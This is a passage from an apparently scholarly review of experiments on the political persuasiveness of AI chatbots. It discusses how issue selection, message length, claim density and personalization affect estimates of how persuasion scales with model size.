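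The adjusted effects of the 60 chosen stances ranged from 10.1 to 21.3 percentage points in the earlier data, and the lowest was at the 66th percentile of the full set. Because the selection had to cover every policy area, 21 of the 60 were not among the 60 most persuasive, and one ranked as low as 235th. These stances are a sensible choice for testing disclosure, but results based on them probably overstate how easily people change their minds on politics in general.

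They probably also overstate how persuadable people are on these particular stances. The earlier studies had only about 100 persuasive conversations per stance, so chance affected the measured effects considerably, and stances whose effects came out high by chance were more likely to make the list. In the new experiment, agreement rose by 12.6 points among people who received no disclosure. This is towards the bottom of the earlier range, which is consistent with chance having inflated the original estimates. But the new figure is a simple before-and-after change from conversations with a different model, GPT-5.6-terra, and everyone in the experiment faced persuasion, so it can't be compared with how much agreement would have changed anyway.

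The same kind of luck could bias a scaling slope. Suppose researchers choose the issues on which a large model did best, then compare it with a small model using the same data. The comparison will include the large model's lucky results but not the small model's, so the slope will look too steep. Using one set of conversations to choose the issues and another to measure the slope removes this bias.

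In the experiment, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr randomly assigned each participant one of the 60 stances. Telling people about the chatbot's goal and instructions cut the change in agreement roughly in half. When they split the stances by expected persuadability, this disclosure reduced the change by 6.2 points in the less persuadable half and 7.6 in the more persuadable half. The difference of about 1.5 points has a margin of error of roughly 5 points. An experiment can clearly show that something changes persuasion on average and still be far too small to show whether the effect is larger on more persuadable issues. The same problem arises when estimating a persuasion slope.

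### Similar rankings on two issues

Chen and colleagues provide the best evidence that the choice of issue might not matter much for comparisons between models. Across two experiments, they randomly assigned 19,145 Americans to one of two issues, raising the federal minimum wage to $15 or letting illegal immigrants pay lower in-state college tuition. Participants either talked to one of several leading models or saw no persuasive content, and some in the tuition group watched a campaign video instead. The main outcome was the percentage of people on the persuader's side, so the results are not on the same scale as average agreement from 0 to 100.

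In the August 2025 experiment, the models argued for in-state tuition and against the minimum wage increase:

| Model | Tuition | Minimum wage | Difference between issues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4 pp | 15.9 pp | 6.5 pp |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20.9 pp | 14.1 pp | 6.8 pp |
| GPT-4.1 | 19.0 pp | 11.7 pp | 7.3 pp |
| Grok 4 | 18.8 pp | 12.7 pp | 6.1 pp |

The models rank in almost the same order on both issues; only GPT-4.1 and Grok 4 change places. In the November experiment, the order was identical on both: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Grok 4. If the rankings on the two issues were unrelated, four models would have a 1 in 24 chance of finishing in the same order. Chen and colleagues conclude that a model's persuasive ability generalizes across issues.

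The gaps between models are a stronger argument than the rankings. In August, the tuition issue added between 6.1 and 7.3 pp for every model, so the choice of issue changed the level of persuasion but barely changed the differences between models. If models of different sizes behaved like this, the slope would be the same on both issues. Claude led Grok by 3.6 pp on tuition and 3.2 pp on the minimum wage, but with standard errors of 1.1 to 1.4 pp, the margin of error on the difference between those leads could be as much as 5 pp. The data therefore can't rule out that the tuition issue multiplied every model's effect by about 1.5, which would make Claude's lead there 4.8 pp.

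The November experiment shows how similar rankings can hide different gaps. The models always argued against the participant's own view, so opponents of in-state tuition heard arguments for it and supporters heard arguments against it. Chen and colleagues then averaged the two directions. With their method, an average of just two results has a standard error of about half the gap between them. The published standard errors for tuition are unusually large, at 6.7 to 12.1 pp, and imply roughly the following effects:

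| Model | Persuading opponents to support tuition | Persuading supporters to oppose it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31 pp | 7 pp |
| GPT-5 | 23 pp | 9 pp |
| Gemini 3 | 25 pp | 5 pp |
| Grok 4 | 19 pp | 5 pp |

On tuition, Claude's lead over Grok is about 12 pp in one direction and only 2 pp in the other. Averaging the directions gives a lead of 7.3 pp, close to the 6.0 pp on the minimum wage, so the two issues look alike even though the lead on tuition differs greatly by direction. A slope estimated for an issue may therefore apply to only one side of it. This also matters for the American message experiment, where every message on an issue argued for the same side.

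Everyone in the November experiment initially disagreed with the side the model argued, so initial disagreement can't by itself explain why effects were so much larger in one direction. But participants weren't randomly assigned to hear one side or the other. As Chen and colleagues point out, people who opposed in-state tuition may have been easier to persuade than those who supported it, perhaps because they held their views less firmly. Assigning the side at random and measuring confidence beforehand would help separate these explanations.

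A ranking shows which model is ahead but not by how much. AI outperformed the human persuaders on all ten issues, but its lead was three times as large on one issue as on another. The gaps between the models in these experiments are not scaling slopes, because the models also differ in post-training.

Two issues are also too few to show that slopes vary little across issues. Even if researchers knew both slopes exactly, the standard 95% interval for the spread across all issues would run from less than half the observed spread to about 32 times it. If the standard deviation across issues is 0.87 pp per natural-log unit, as it seemed to be in the American message experiment, two issues picked at random would have slopes within 0.5 of each other nearly a third of the time.

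## Experiments on message length and speed

If larger models persuade people partly by supplying more relevant facts and arguments, the 200-word format of the American messages limited how much more persuasive they could be than smaller models.

### How a word limit could flatten a slope

Suppose every model has an effect of 4 pp just from arguing its case, and each relevant claim adds 0.3 pp. A small model can supply four relevant claims on an issue, a model ten times larger can supply ten, and one a hundred times larger can supply twenty. A 200-word message has room for six. (All these figures are invented.)

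| Model | Claims available | Effect without a limit | Claims in 200 words | Effect in 200 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 4 | 5.2 pp | 4 | 5.2 pp |
| 10 times larger | 10 | 7.0 pp | 6 | 5.8 pp |
| 100 times larger | 20 | 10.0 pp | 6 | 5.8 pp |

With the limit, the slope falls from 2.4 to 0.3 percentage points per tenfold increase in model size, and the two larger models look equally persuasive.

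A length limit could also make the slope steeper. When only six claims fit, the choice of claims matters more, and larger models may choose better ones or word them more concisely. The direction of the bias therefore depends on whether large models persuade mainly by making more claims or by choosing better ones.

In the 24-model experiment, the word count of a message did not predict how persuasive it was. This is weak evidence about length in general, because all the messages were roughly 150 to 250 words long. If lengths were spread evenly over that range, their standard deviation would be 29 words, or about the length of one claim. At 0.30 pp per claim, the rate that Hackenburg and colleagues later estimated for British conversations, a message one standard deviation longer than average would be about 0.26 pp more persuasive. With so few readers per message, the standard error would be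 about as large, and a significance test would detect the effect roughly one time in six.

### Holding AI to human length and speed

The best-known experiment with a much wider range of lengths is part of a contest between AI and expert human persuaders. *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) gives the full design of the study, which compared leading models with championship debaters. The study included four experiments, run between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations from 6,923 people.

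In the first three experiments, participants rated one of ten British policy stances. Software then matched them live with a human persuader, a persuasive AI or, in the control group, an AI that chatted about a neutral topic. Conversations ran for two to ten turns and took a median of about 14 minutes. The AI persuaders were commercial models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, all given the prompt that had worked best in the British conversation studies. The fourth experiment measured donations to charity instead of opinions.

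| Persuaders | Number | Preparation | Persuasive effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | None | 4.7 pp |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | Issues a week in advance | 6.9 pp |
| Selected laypeople | 87 | Best performers in a tournament of 1,154 people | 7.2 pp |
| Elite debaters | 56 | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 pp |
| Coached elite debaters | 43 | The same debaters after 8 hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 pp |

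The AI's effect was 13 to 14 percentage points, depending on how the researchers pooled the experiments. The coaching tool let debaters practise against the AI, read its instructions and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations, but it didn't significantly improve their results.

The AI also wrote far more than the human persuaders did. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the human debaters in the first experiment took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. Part of this gap came from the chat software, which blocked pasting and did not let human persuaders type while they waited for a reply.

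In the second experiment, the researchers therefore added a constrained AI, with targets of 51 words and 92 seconds per reply. The delay was easy to impose, but models follow word limits only loosely, so the researchers adjusted each model's target daily:

new target = (E − p × M) / (1 − p)

E is the debaters' average length, M is the model's average so far, and p is the share of the planned conversations already collected. A model that averaged 60 words over the first half would get a target of (51 − 30) / 0.5 = 42 words for the second half. The method matched average length rather than the length of individual messages, and the final average was 55 words.

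The constrained AI was 4.2 pp (95% interval 2.8 to 5.5), or about 30%, less persuasive than the unconstrained one. It was about as persuasive as the coached debaters (difference 0.0 pp, −1.7 to 1.6). The number of fact-checkable claims fell from about 37 to about 12 per conversation. Participants' ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned both fell by nearly 12 points out of 100. Their ratings of enjoyment and of feeling understood fell by only six or seven points.

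Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that AI's advantage probably comes from how fast it produces text. The ratings are consistent with this, but the experiment can't show whether length or speed mattered more, because the constraint changed both. Waiting a minute and a half gives people time to think of objections and may also make them lose interest. The constraint also made AI seem more human, by 7.5 points.

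Researchers can vary delay separately from message length. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026), participants waited 2, 9 or 20 seconds for a model to begin its answer, regardless of the answer's length. Their tasks included improving a draft email, so the study isn't evidence about persuasion, but its method would be useful in a persuasion experiment.

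The constraint experiment also gives no persuasion scaling slope, because the published loss of 4.2 pp is an average over several leading models. A small model might lose less because it has fewer claims to leave out, or more if it can't make a good case in 55 words.

### Shorter replies without the delay

In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) changed only the length of the AI's messages. Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. GPT-4 then argued against it. For one randomly chosen group, the researchers told the model to keep its replies "as short as possible while still being persuasive".

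| | Ordinary replies | Concise replies |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 333 | 137 |
| Words from the model per conversation | 1,226 | 588 |
| Factual claims per conversation | 26.2 | 17.7 |
| Average fall in belief | 10.9 points | 13.8 points |

After adjustment for initial belief, the concise replies reduced belief by 2.7 points more than the ordinary ones, with an interval from 1.5 points less to 6.9 points more. The experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was at least 6 or 7 points, so it can't rule out an effect of length. But the result does make it unlikely that halving the text makes replies much less persuasive.

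The model cut words by 52% but claims by only 32%. It dropped much of the friendly, rapport-building material and kept most of the evidence, so the number of claims per 100 words rose from 2.1 to 3.0. Similarly, the constrained AI's replies shrank by 81%, while its claims fell by about two thirds. A word limit therefore reduces claims proportionally less than words. At 3.0 claims per 100 words, a 200-word message would contain about six claims, less than a quarter of the number GPT-4 made in an ordinary conversation.

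The ability to compress messages this way may vary with model size. If small models keep the pleasantries and drop the evidence, a word limit will reduce their persuasiveness more than that of large models, and persuasion will increase more steeply with model size under the limit. Costello and colleagues tested only one model in this experiment, so their results can't show whether that happens.

Message length may also affect conspiracy beliefs differently from policy opinions. One well-chosen fact can undermine a specific claim about a past event, but a view on net zero or immigration involves weighing several considerations, so more arguments may help even when no single one is decisive.

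### The evidence on claim density

The idea that persuasion depends on the number of claims comes mainly from the British conversation studies. Hackenburg and colleagues randomly gave the models one of eight prompts, including storytelling, moral arguments and a basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible. The *information prompt*, which told models to concentrate on facts and evidence, had the largest effect, at 10.6 pp compared with 8.3 pp for the basic prompt. The prompts for moral reframing and for deep canvassing, in which the persuader first draws out the other person's views, did worse than the basic one.

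To measure *claim density*, the researchers had GPT-4o count the fact-checkable claims in about 91,000 conversations. Its counts correlated at 0.87 with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample of messages. The researchers compared each prompt's average claim count with its average effect on opinion. Each additional claim was associated with 0.30 percentage points more persuasion (95% interval 0.23 to 0.38).

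Random assignment makes this better evidence than a comparison of individual conversations, in which talkative or curious participants might both draw out more claims and be easier to persuade. But the prompts changed more than the number of claims. A model that switches from telling stories to citing statistics also changes its tone, and the figure of 0.30 includes the effects of any such changes. With only eight prompts, the correlation between claims and persuasion was also imprecise, at 0.76 with an interval from 0.05 to 0.99.

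In a second analysis, the researchers used every randomized feature of the studies: model, post-training, prompt and personalization. They predicted the number of claims in each condition, then used that prediction to explain opinions after the conversation. They compared the result with a model that ignored claims and with one that predicted attitude change from the conditions directly:

share explained = (fit with claims − fit without claims) / (best possible fit − fit without claims)

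Claims explained 44% of the differences in persuasion between conditions across all models, and 75% for models with their developers' own post-training. These figures don't measure how well claims explain why one person changes their mind and another doesn't.

The pattern also held in the expert-human study, where the logarithm of the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in average persuasive effect across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders. When Hackenburg and colleagues put the number of claims and word count in the same model, the number of claims was more strongly associated with persuasion. Adjusting for it reduced AI's lead over humans to about 1 percentage point, which was not significantly different from zero.

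One comparison in the same data fits less well. Coaching raised the number of claims debaters made per conversation by 1.6, or 54%, which implies an increase from about 3 to about 4.6. The constrained AI made about 12 claims and did no better. Either each of the debaters' claims was more persuasive, or the debaters had other strengths that the AI lacked.

### Why twenty-five fewer claims cost only 4.2 points

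If every claim is worth 0.30 pp, the constrained AI should have lost 25 × 0.30 = 7.5 pp. Its actual loss was 4.2. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because the published interval for the value of a claim gives a predicted loss of 5.8 to 9.5 pp, while the interval for the observed loss ends at 5.5. The same rate also does poorly elsewhere:

| Comparison | Change in claims | Predicted at 0.30 pp per claim | Observed |
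|---|---|---|---|
| AI held to human length and speed | −25 | −7.5 pp | −4.2 pp |
| Concise replies about conspiracy theories | −8.5 | −2.6 points | +2.7 points |
| Most persuasive British conditions, against the average | +16.5 | +5.0 pp | +6.5 pp |
| Reward model choosing replies for the open Llama models | +1.15 | +0.35 pp | +2.32 pp |

Diminishing returns explain part of this. The average British conversation contained 5.6 claims, so the rate of 0.30 comes mostly from conversations with far fewer claims than those in the expert-human study. The thirtieth claim probably adds less than the fifth. If each *doubling* of claims adds the same amount, the drop from 37 to 12 claims implies an amount of about 2.6 pp. The rise from 5.6 to 22.1 claims in the most persuasive British conditions would then add 5.1 pp, not far from the observed 6.5. Concise replies would reduce the effect by 1.5 points,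 which is at the edge of the interval that Costello and colleagues found.

A model under a word limit may also drop its weakest claims first, so the omitted claims would be less persuasive than average. The 0.30 figure may also have been too high already if the information prompt helped in ways unrelated to the number of claims.

The reward model, which chose among draft replies, provides the clearest evidence that persuasion depends on more than the number of claims. It made the Llama models much more persuasive but added only about one claim per conversation. Even if each doubling of the number of claims added 2.6 pp, the extra claim would explain the whole gain only if the models had started from about 1.3 claims. The reward model probably also chose better claims or better ways of presenting them.

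For another group in the conspiracy experiment, Costello and colleagues told GPT-4 to persuade people without facts or reasoned counterarguments. Specific empirical claims fell from about 12 per conversation to 0.7, and the reduction in belief was 7.2 points smaller than with ordinary replies. This weakened persuasion far more than removing a third of the claims did. However, the instruction also removed other things, including sources and logical rebuttals, and it may simply have made the model argue badly.

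### When the information prompt backfires

Chen and colleagues used the same information prompt in their two American experiments and found no overall advantage over a plain request to persuade. The averages hide large differences between models:

| Model | Plain prompt | Information prompt | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| *August 2025* | | | |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18.5 pp | 19.2 pp | +0.7 pp |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.4 pp | 18.2 pp | +1.8 pp |
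| Grok 4 | 14.8 pp | 15.6 pp | +0.8 pp |
| GPT-4.1 | 17.1 pp | 12.7 pp | −4.4 pp |
| *November 2025* | | | |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 pp | 20.3 pp | +2.9 pp |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 pp | 13.6 pp | −2.3 pp |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 pp | 13.7 pp | +3.3 pp |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 pp | 11.0 pp | −9.4 pp |

The harm to the GPT models is better established than the benefit to Claude and Grok. In August, each difference had a standard error of about 1.6 pp, so GPT-4.1's drop is clear, but the gains for Claude and Grok could easily be due to chance. Claude and Grok gained again in November, though those estimates are less precise.

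These differences are large enough to change the models' ranking. GPT-5 was the most persuasive of the November models with the plain prompt and the least persuasive with the information prompt.

Chen and colleagues also had GPT-5.2 rate 4,790 conversations from 1 to 5 on ten strategies. Using explicit sources, evidence and numbers was almost unrelated to attitude change. Each extra rating point was associated with a shift of 0.007 on a five-point opinion scale (95% interval −0.013 to 0.026). Even at the top of that interval, a conversation rated 5 would move people only about 2.6 points out of 100 further than one rated 1. Urging people to take action, such as signing a petition, had by far the strongest positive association with attitude change, and GPT-5 did this unusually often with the plain prompt.

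The analysis is correlational, as Chen and colleagues stress. A model may suggest signing a petition because the person has already been persuaded, which would make calls to action look too effective. It may also cite more statistics because the person is resisting, which would make evidence look useless. The rating measures how prominent the evidence is, not the number of claims. The conversations were also long, so even those with the plain prompt may have included enough facts that adding more had little effect.

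The two projects' results still conflict, since the information prompt was randomly assigned in both and helped on average in Britain but not in America. Chen and colleagues suggest that the choice of models explains the difference, which fits their own results. The choice of issues may matter as well. Chen and colleagues used only two, both long debated in the United States, while the British studies used hundreds. Facts may be more persuasive on issues where people have heard fewer of them.

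### How general the mechanism is

The expert-human study leaves open why more claims would persuade people. Hackenburg and colleagues give three possibilities, which have different implications for model size.

If each claim adds a small persuasive effect, models with more knowledge have an advantage when messages are long enough to include it, and a word limit flattens the slope of persuasion against model size. If a longer list only raises the chance that one argument suits the reader, a model that can predict the right argument needs fewer words, and larger models might keep their lead even in short messages. If people treat the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case, a small model could do just as well by producing many claims of any quality.

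Knowing more true facts, one of the more obvious advantages of a large model, may matter less for persuasion than the ability to keep producing claims. In the expert-human study, the number of accurate claims predicted persuasion less well than the total number of claims. In the British studies, larger models with identical post-training made more accurate claims, but accuracy did not seem to be what persuaded people.

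In *Reasoning or Rambling?* (2025), language models tried to persuade other language models under different length limits. Longer arguments were more persuasive overall, but the gains tended to shrink as length increased, and very long texts could lose focus. The study had no human participants, so it doesn't show whether people would lose interest in longer arguments.

*Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) looks at real petitions. Before the platform offered AI writing help, longer petitions were more likely to succeed. Afterward, petitions became longer, but within the range of lengths typical of AI text, greater length no longer predicted success. The study is observational, and a petition's success depends on much besides persuasion. Length plausibly indicated a committed author until anyone could get 200 words from AI.

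### From claims to model size

Claim density can explain the persuasion scaling slope only if larger models make more claims. The British slope for identically trained models, 1.83 pp per tenfold increase in compute, adds up to about 6.8 pp between the smallest and the largest. If each extra claim adds 0.30 pp, the largest model would have to make some 23 more claims per conversation than the smallest, which is implausible because that is four times the number in an average conversation. If each doubling of the number of claims adds 2.6 pp, the number would have to rise about sixfold, for example from 2 to 12, which is possible. The public replication materials should allow someone to check how the number of claims rose with model size.

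Post-training can change how many claims a model makes even if its size stays the same. With the information prompt, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, and fewer than 10 with other prompts. The prompt increased claims much less in the August 2024 version, which is thought to be the same size. A difference in claim density between two commercial models is therefore weak evidence about scale.

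By late 2026, no experiment with human participants appears to have crossed message length with model size. The simplest version would need two models of different sizes with identical post-training, each writing both short and long replies at the same speed. Suppose short replies reduce the large model's persuasive effect by 4.2 pp and the small model's by 2 pp. If answers have a standard deviation of 15 points after accounting for initial opinions, about 1,500 conversations in each of the four groups would give an 80% chance of detecting the 2.2 pp difference. The total of 6,000 conversations is less than a third of the number in the expert-human study. Delaying replies in half of them would begin to separate the effects of length and speed, but testing how delay changes the slope of persuasion against model size would take more conversations.

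## Experiments on personalization

A conversation lets a model make more claims and gives it information about the other person. Researchers usually test *personalization* by giving the model such information before it writes anything. If larger models use this information better, persuasion will rise more steeply with model size for a campaign that has data on its audience than for one that sends everyone the same text.

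### Data in advance and adaptation during the conversation

A campaign can tailor a text to facts it already has about a voter, such as age and party. A model in a conversation can also adapt to what the person writes, even if it started with no information about them. In most experiments, "personalization" refers only to the first kind of tailoring.

A message written without personal data can't be tailored to an individual reader. In the American message experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues showed each text to about 27 people. In the British studies, however, even a model in a "non-personalized" conversation, with no data about the participant in advance, could respond to what the participant wrote. Two of the eight persuasion strategies, deep canvassing and moral reframing, required it to ask about the participant's views or values first.

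The gain from personal data therefore has a different baseline in each format. Without that data, a model writing a message knows nothing about the reader, but a model in a conversation can learn about the person along the way, so the gain there comes from knowing it before the first reply. Adapting to people may still be useful even if the gain in conversation is small, because the comparison group may get much of that adaptation too.

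Consistent with this, participants in the first British study wrote about 0.3 fewer messages when the model had personal data, and the number fell under all eight strategies in both rounds of conversation. Fewer questions are needed when the model already has someone's reasons, although people may also have left earlier because the tailored replies interested them less.

### GPT-4 messages tailored to ten attributes

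Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, report an early large test with single messages. In July 2023, 8,587 Americans gave their age, gender, ethnicity, education, religion, occupation, location, party, ideology and political engagement. GPT-4 then wrote most of them a message of about 200 words on the spot, arguing for one of four issue stances. Chance decided what it knew about the reader:

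- 64% got a message based on one, three, five, seven or nine correct attributes.
- 16% got a message written without personal data.
- 10% got a message based on attributes that were wrong for them.
- 10% formed the control group and read nothing.

| Issue | No data | Correct data | Wrong data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 6.37 pp | 8.02 pp | 8.03 pp |
| Sanctions on China | 11.94 pp | 7.29 pp | 4.21 pp |
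| Support for NATO | 8.37 pp | 5.62 pp | 0.96 pp |
| Renewable energy | 1.07 pp | 0.41 pp | 0.14 pp |
| Weighted average | 6.20 pp | 4.83 pp | 3.12 pp |

Messages based on correct data were on average 1.4 pp less persuasive than untargeted ones, but the difference was not significant (P = 0.226). That P-value implies an interval of roughly −3.6 to 0.9 pp, so a gain of several points is unlikely but a gain of half a point is still possible. Each extra attribute added a non-significant 0.13 pp. On renewable energy, initial support was so high that no message had a detectable effect, so that issue provides little evidence about targeting.

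The targeted and untargeted prompts differed in more than the data. For example, the targeted prompt included an instruction not to mention the reader's attributes, which may have made the writing worse. The group with wrong data used the same prompt as the group with correct data, so comparing the two isolates the effect of accuracy. On NATO, correct data outperformed wrong data by 4.7 pp (P < .001), so the data about the reader clearly affected the result, but GPT-4 still did better with no data at all. Averaged over the four issues, the advantage of correct data over wrong data was 1.7 pp and not significant.

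Hackenburg and Margetts offer three explanations. The best case for a policy may not depend on who is reading. GPT-4 may misjudge what particular groups think. Or its training may lead it to treat everyone in a group like the group's most typical member, which could produce stereotyped and off-putting messages. Larger models might overcome the last two problems but could do little about the first.

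Teeny and Matz, who also study personalized persuasion, objected in a letter that GPT-4 had barely tailored the messages and that simple demographic data is a poor substitute for psychological profiles. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, agreed that the messages were barely tailored but answered that campaigns actually have and use demographic data. They expect later experiments to find some advantage for AI personalization.

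*Persuasion with Large Language Models* (Noels, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024), a survey that now covers research up to October 2025, concludes that other results are mixed. According to the survey, Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting in the age of generative artificial intelligence*, found that people judged political ads more persuasive when the ads matched their personality. But people can judge an ad persuasive without changing their minds, and the tailored messages that Argyle and colleagues tested did not clearly change more minds than a general one.

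### Three methods in the British conversations

Hackenburg and colleagues randomly gave or withheld personal data in about half of their persuasive conversations, and they used the data in three ways:

- **In the prompt.** In Study 1, the model received the participant's own explanation of their view. The paper says that it also received their initial rating, but the prompt printed in the supplement includes only the explanation.
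- **In fine-tuning.** In Study 2, the researchers trained models on persuasive conversations, about half of which came with the participant's rating, reasons, demographics and politics, and with how confident they were and how important they found the issue.
- **In the reward model.** In Studies 2 and 3, the reward model that picked the most promising draft reply had learned from similar data, and it received the participant's details in half of the conversations.

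The supplement gives eleven separate estimates of the gain:

| Conversations | Models | Persuasion training | Gain from personal data | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1, ten issues | Open | None | 0.06 pp | −0.54 to 0.66 |
| Study 1, ten issues | Developers' versions | None | −0.06 pp | −0.77 to 0.65 |
| Study 1, 697 issues | GPT-4o | None | 0.62 pp | 0.23 to 1.01 |
| Study 2 | Llama | None | 0.25 pp | −0.43 to 0.93 |
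| Study 2 | Llama | Fine-tuning | 0.02 pp | −0.81 to 0.85 |
| Study 2 | Llama | Reward model | 0.89 pp | 0.02 to 1.77 |
| Study 2 | Llama | Both | 0.94 pp | 0.06 to 1.81 |
| Study 2 | Developers' versions | None | −0.20 pp | −1.55 to 1.16 |
| Study 2 | Developers' versions | Reward model | 0.78 pp | −0.60 to 2.17 |
| Study 3 | Developers' versions | None | 0.77 pp | 0.12 to 1.42 |
| Study 3 | Developers' versions | Reward model | 0.35 pp | −0.32 to 1.01 |

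Personalization adds a weighted average of 0.43 pp (0.22 to 0.64) to the 8.5 pp effect measured without personal data. No estimate exceeds 1 pp, though several intervals extend above it. Among identically trained models, the persuasive effect rises by 1.83 pp with each tenfold increase in compute. At that rate, multiplying compute by about 1.7 would add as much as the personal data does.

The estimates vary about as much as we would expect by chance if the true gain were 0.43 pp everywhere. Personal data seemed to help the Llama models more when a reward model chose the replies (about 0.9 pp, against 0.2 pp without one), but this difference falls just short of significance and there is no sign of it in Study 3. The single GPT-4o estimate of 0.62 pp makes up more than a quarter of the weight in the average.

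Unlike the microtargeting experiment, the British studies had no group with wrong data, so the 0.43 pp estimate includes any effect of the extra wording in the personalized prompts. In Study 1, for instance, this wording repeated the instruction to be as persuasive as possible.

The researchers also randomized the use of personal data among people who read a single message, but they estimated the gain from personalization only for conversations. The readers' results would still allow a comparison between the two formats, with the same kind of personal data in both. The comparison would be weak, because the roughly 2,400 readers in the two studies would be enough to reliably detect only a gain of about 2 pp or more.

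### Half a point and an 81% increase in odds

In the debate study by Salvi and colleagues, GPT-4 with personal data had 81% higher odds of increasing participants' agreement than a human opponent without that data. This result does not contradict the gain of 0.43 pp, because the two figures measure different things.

The biggest difference is the comparison group. The 81% combines GPT-4's advantage over an ordinary person with the advantage of having personal data. The British figure comes from comparing a model with personal data to the same model without it. The closest equivalent in the debate study is the corrected comparison between GPT-4 with and without the data, which gives 49% higher odds, with an interval from −3% to 128%.

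The studies also used different scales, five points in the debate study and 0–100 in the British one, so their results can be compared only roughly. The British standard errors imply that final answers vary by about 16 points among people with the same initial attitude. With that spread, the usual conversion from odds to standard deviations equates the debate study's 49% higher odds with a gain of about 3.5 pp, and the British study's 0.43 pp with about 5% higher odds. Because 5% is well inside the interval for the debate comparison, the debate study is compatible with a gain as small as the British one.

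The true gains from personalization may also differ. GPT-4 had only demographic and political facts about its opponents, whereas the models in the British experiments had people's own reasons and sometimes much more information. The topics also differed, and the debaters had to defend an assigned side. Any of these differences could make personal data more or less useful, and the debate study is too small to show which ones matter.

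### Whether larger models gain more from personal data

A simple model shows what size could change. Suppose half the audience responds best to one argument and half to another, and the right argument moves a person *h* points further than the wrong one. If a model picks the right argument for a share *q* of people, its advantage over sending everyone the same argument is

gain = h × (q − ½)

With h = 2 pp, a model that is right about 70% of people gains 0.4 pp from tailoring, and a perfect one gains 1 pp. A model that is right about only 40% loses 0.2 pp, so it would do better without tailoring.

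A larger model may raise q by predicting better what will persuade someone. If most people respond to the same arguments, it can do little to raise h, although writing more varied arguments might raise it somewhat. Hackenburg and colleagues interpret their small average gain as support for theories that people differ little in what persuades them, which would mean that h is small. But a large h with a q only slightly above one half would produce the same average, and larger models would then have much to gain by predicting better.

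As with the gain from conversation, a small average gain from personal data can hide a change in slope. If four models, each ten times larger than the last, gained −0.5, 0.1, 0.7 and 1.3 pp from the data (invented figures), the average gain would be only 0.4 pp, but the slope would be steeper by 0.6 pp per tenfold increase in size. In conversation, the data could plausibly help small models more, because a large model may work out from a few replies what a small model has to be told in advance.

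The supplement does not settle this, because it breaks down the results by study, model type and persuasion training but not by individual model or size. Pooling its estimates gives a gain of 0.35 pp for the open models and 0.48 pp for developers' versions, a difference of 0.13 pp with an interval from about −0.30 to 0.56 pp. The developers' versions had roughly seven times as much compute on average, but they also differed in post-training and were tested on a different mix of issues. The difference would therefore be weak evidence about the effect of size even if the interval were narrow.

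The American message experiment can't show how the gain from personal data grows with model size, because none of its messages used personal data. A message experiment that did vary it would show this only for a format in which the model otherwise knows nothing about the reader. The answer could be different for conversations.

In the British conversations, the model had personal data about half the time. If the gain from that data grows by *d* with each tenfold increase in compute, the published slopes are roughly the slope without the data plus *d*/2. If *d* were 0.6 pp, the published slope of 1.83 pp for identically trained models would be the average of a slope of about 1.5 pp without personal data and one of about 2.1 pp with it.

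The researchers could estimate d from data they already have. In Study 1, ten open models with identical post-training held 13,219 persuasive conversations on the ten issues, about half of them with personal data. A rough calculation from the published standard errors suggests that these data would give d a margin of error of about 0.5 pp per tenfold increase in compute. The margin would be somewhat larger if personalization works better with some models or issues for reasons unrelated to model size. The researchers would have about an 80% chance of detecting a d of 0.75 pp, but they would probably miss a d of 0.2 pp.

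## Meta-analyses and studies closer to ordinary use

No single experiment covers many issues, formats and model sizes at once, so researchers also combine separate studies in a *meta-analysis*, giving more weight to more precise estimates. This gives a more reliable average effect and shows how much results vary between studies. Pooling is much less useful for measuring the persuasion scaling slope, because studies of larger models tend to differ in other ways too.

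### Why pooled effects give a misleading slope

Early experimenters mostly had models write short messages. Later ones more often had newer models hold conversations, with longer replies and on different issues. Suppose that a tenfold increase in size truly adds 1 pp, dialogue adds 3 pp, and an unfamiliar issue adds 2 pp. Four studies run a year apart might then look like this (all figures are invented):

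| Study | Relative size of model | Format | Issue | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | Message | Familiar | 4 pp |
| B | 10 | Message | Familiar | 5 pp |
| C | 100 | Dialogue | Familiar | 9 pp |
| D | 1,000 | Dialogue | Unfamiliar | 12 pp |

A straight line through the four effects rises by 2.8 pp per tenfold increase, nearly three times the true slope. Adding format to the equation lowers the estimate to 2 pp. Adding the issue as well lowers it to the true 1 pp, but that estimate comes entirely from studies A and B, which both used messages. With both included, the equation also has as many coefficients as studies, so it would fit any four results perfectly.

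Results also differed between two projects by the same team. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) found Claude 3.7 Sonnet about as persuasive as campaign advertisements. In the team's later tests, newer models outperformed an advertisement. Both projects included in-state tuition for illegal immigrants, but the improvement may not come from the models alone, because the chatbot in the earlier experiment wrote a median of 281 words per conversation and the later ones wrote 614 to 757.

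A safer method is to estimate a slope within each study, where all models are tested on the same issues in the same format, and then average the slopes. Hackenburg and colleagues used meta-analysis similarly in the American message experiment, treating each of the 24 models as a small study. Only two projects have measured such slopes, too few to show how the slope varies with format.

### What the meta-analyses found

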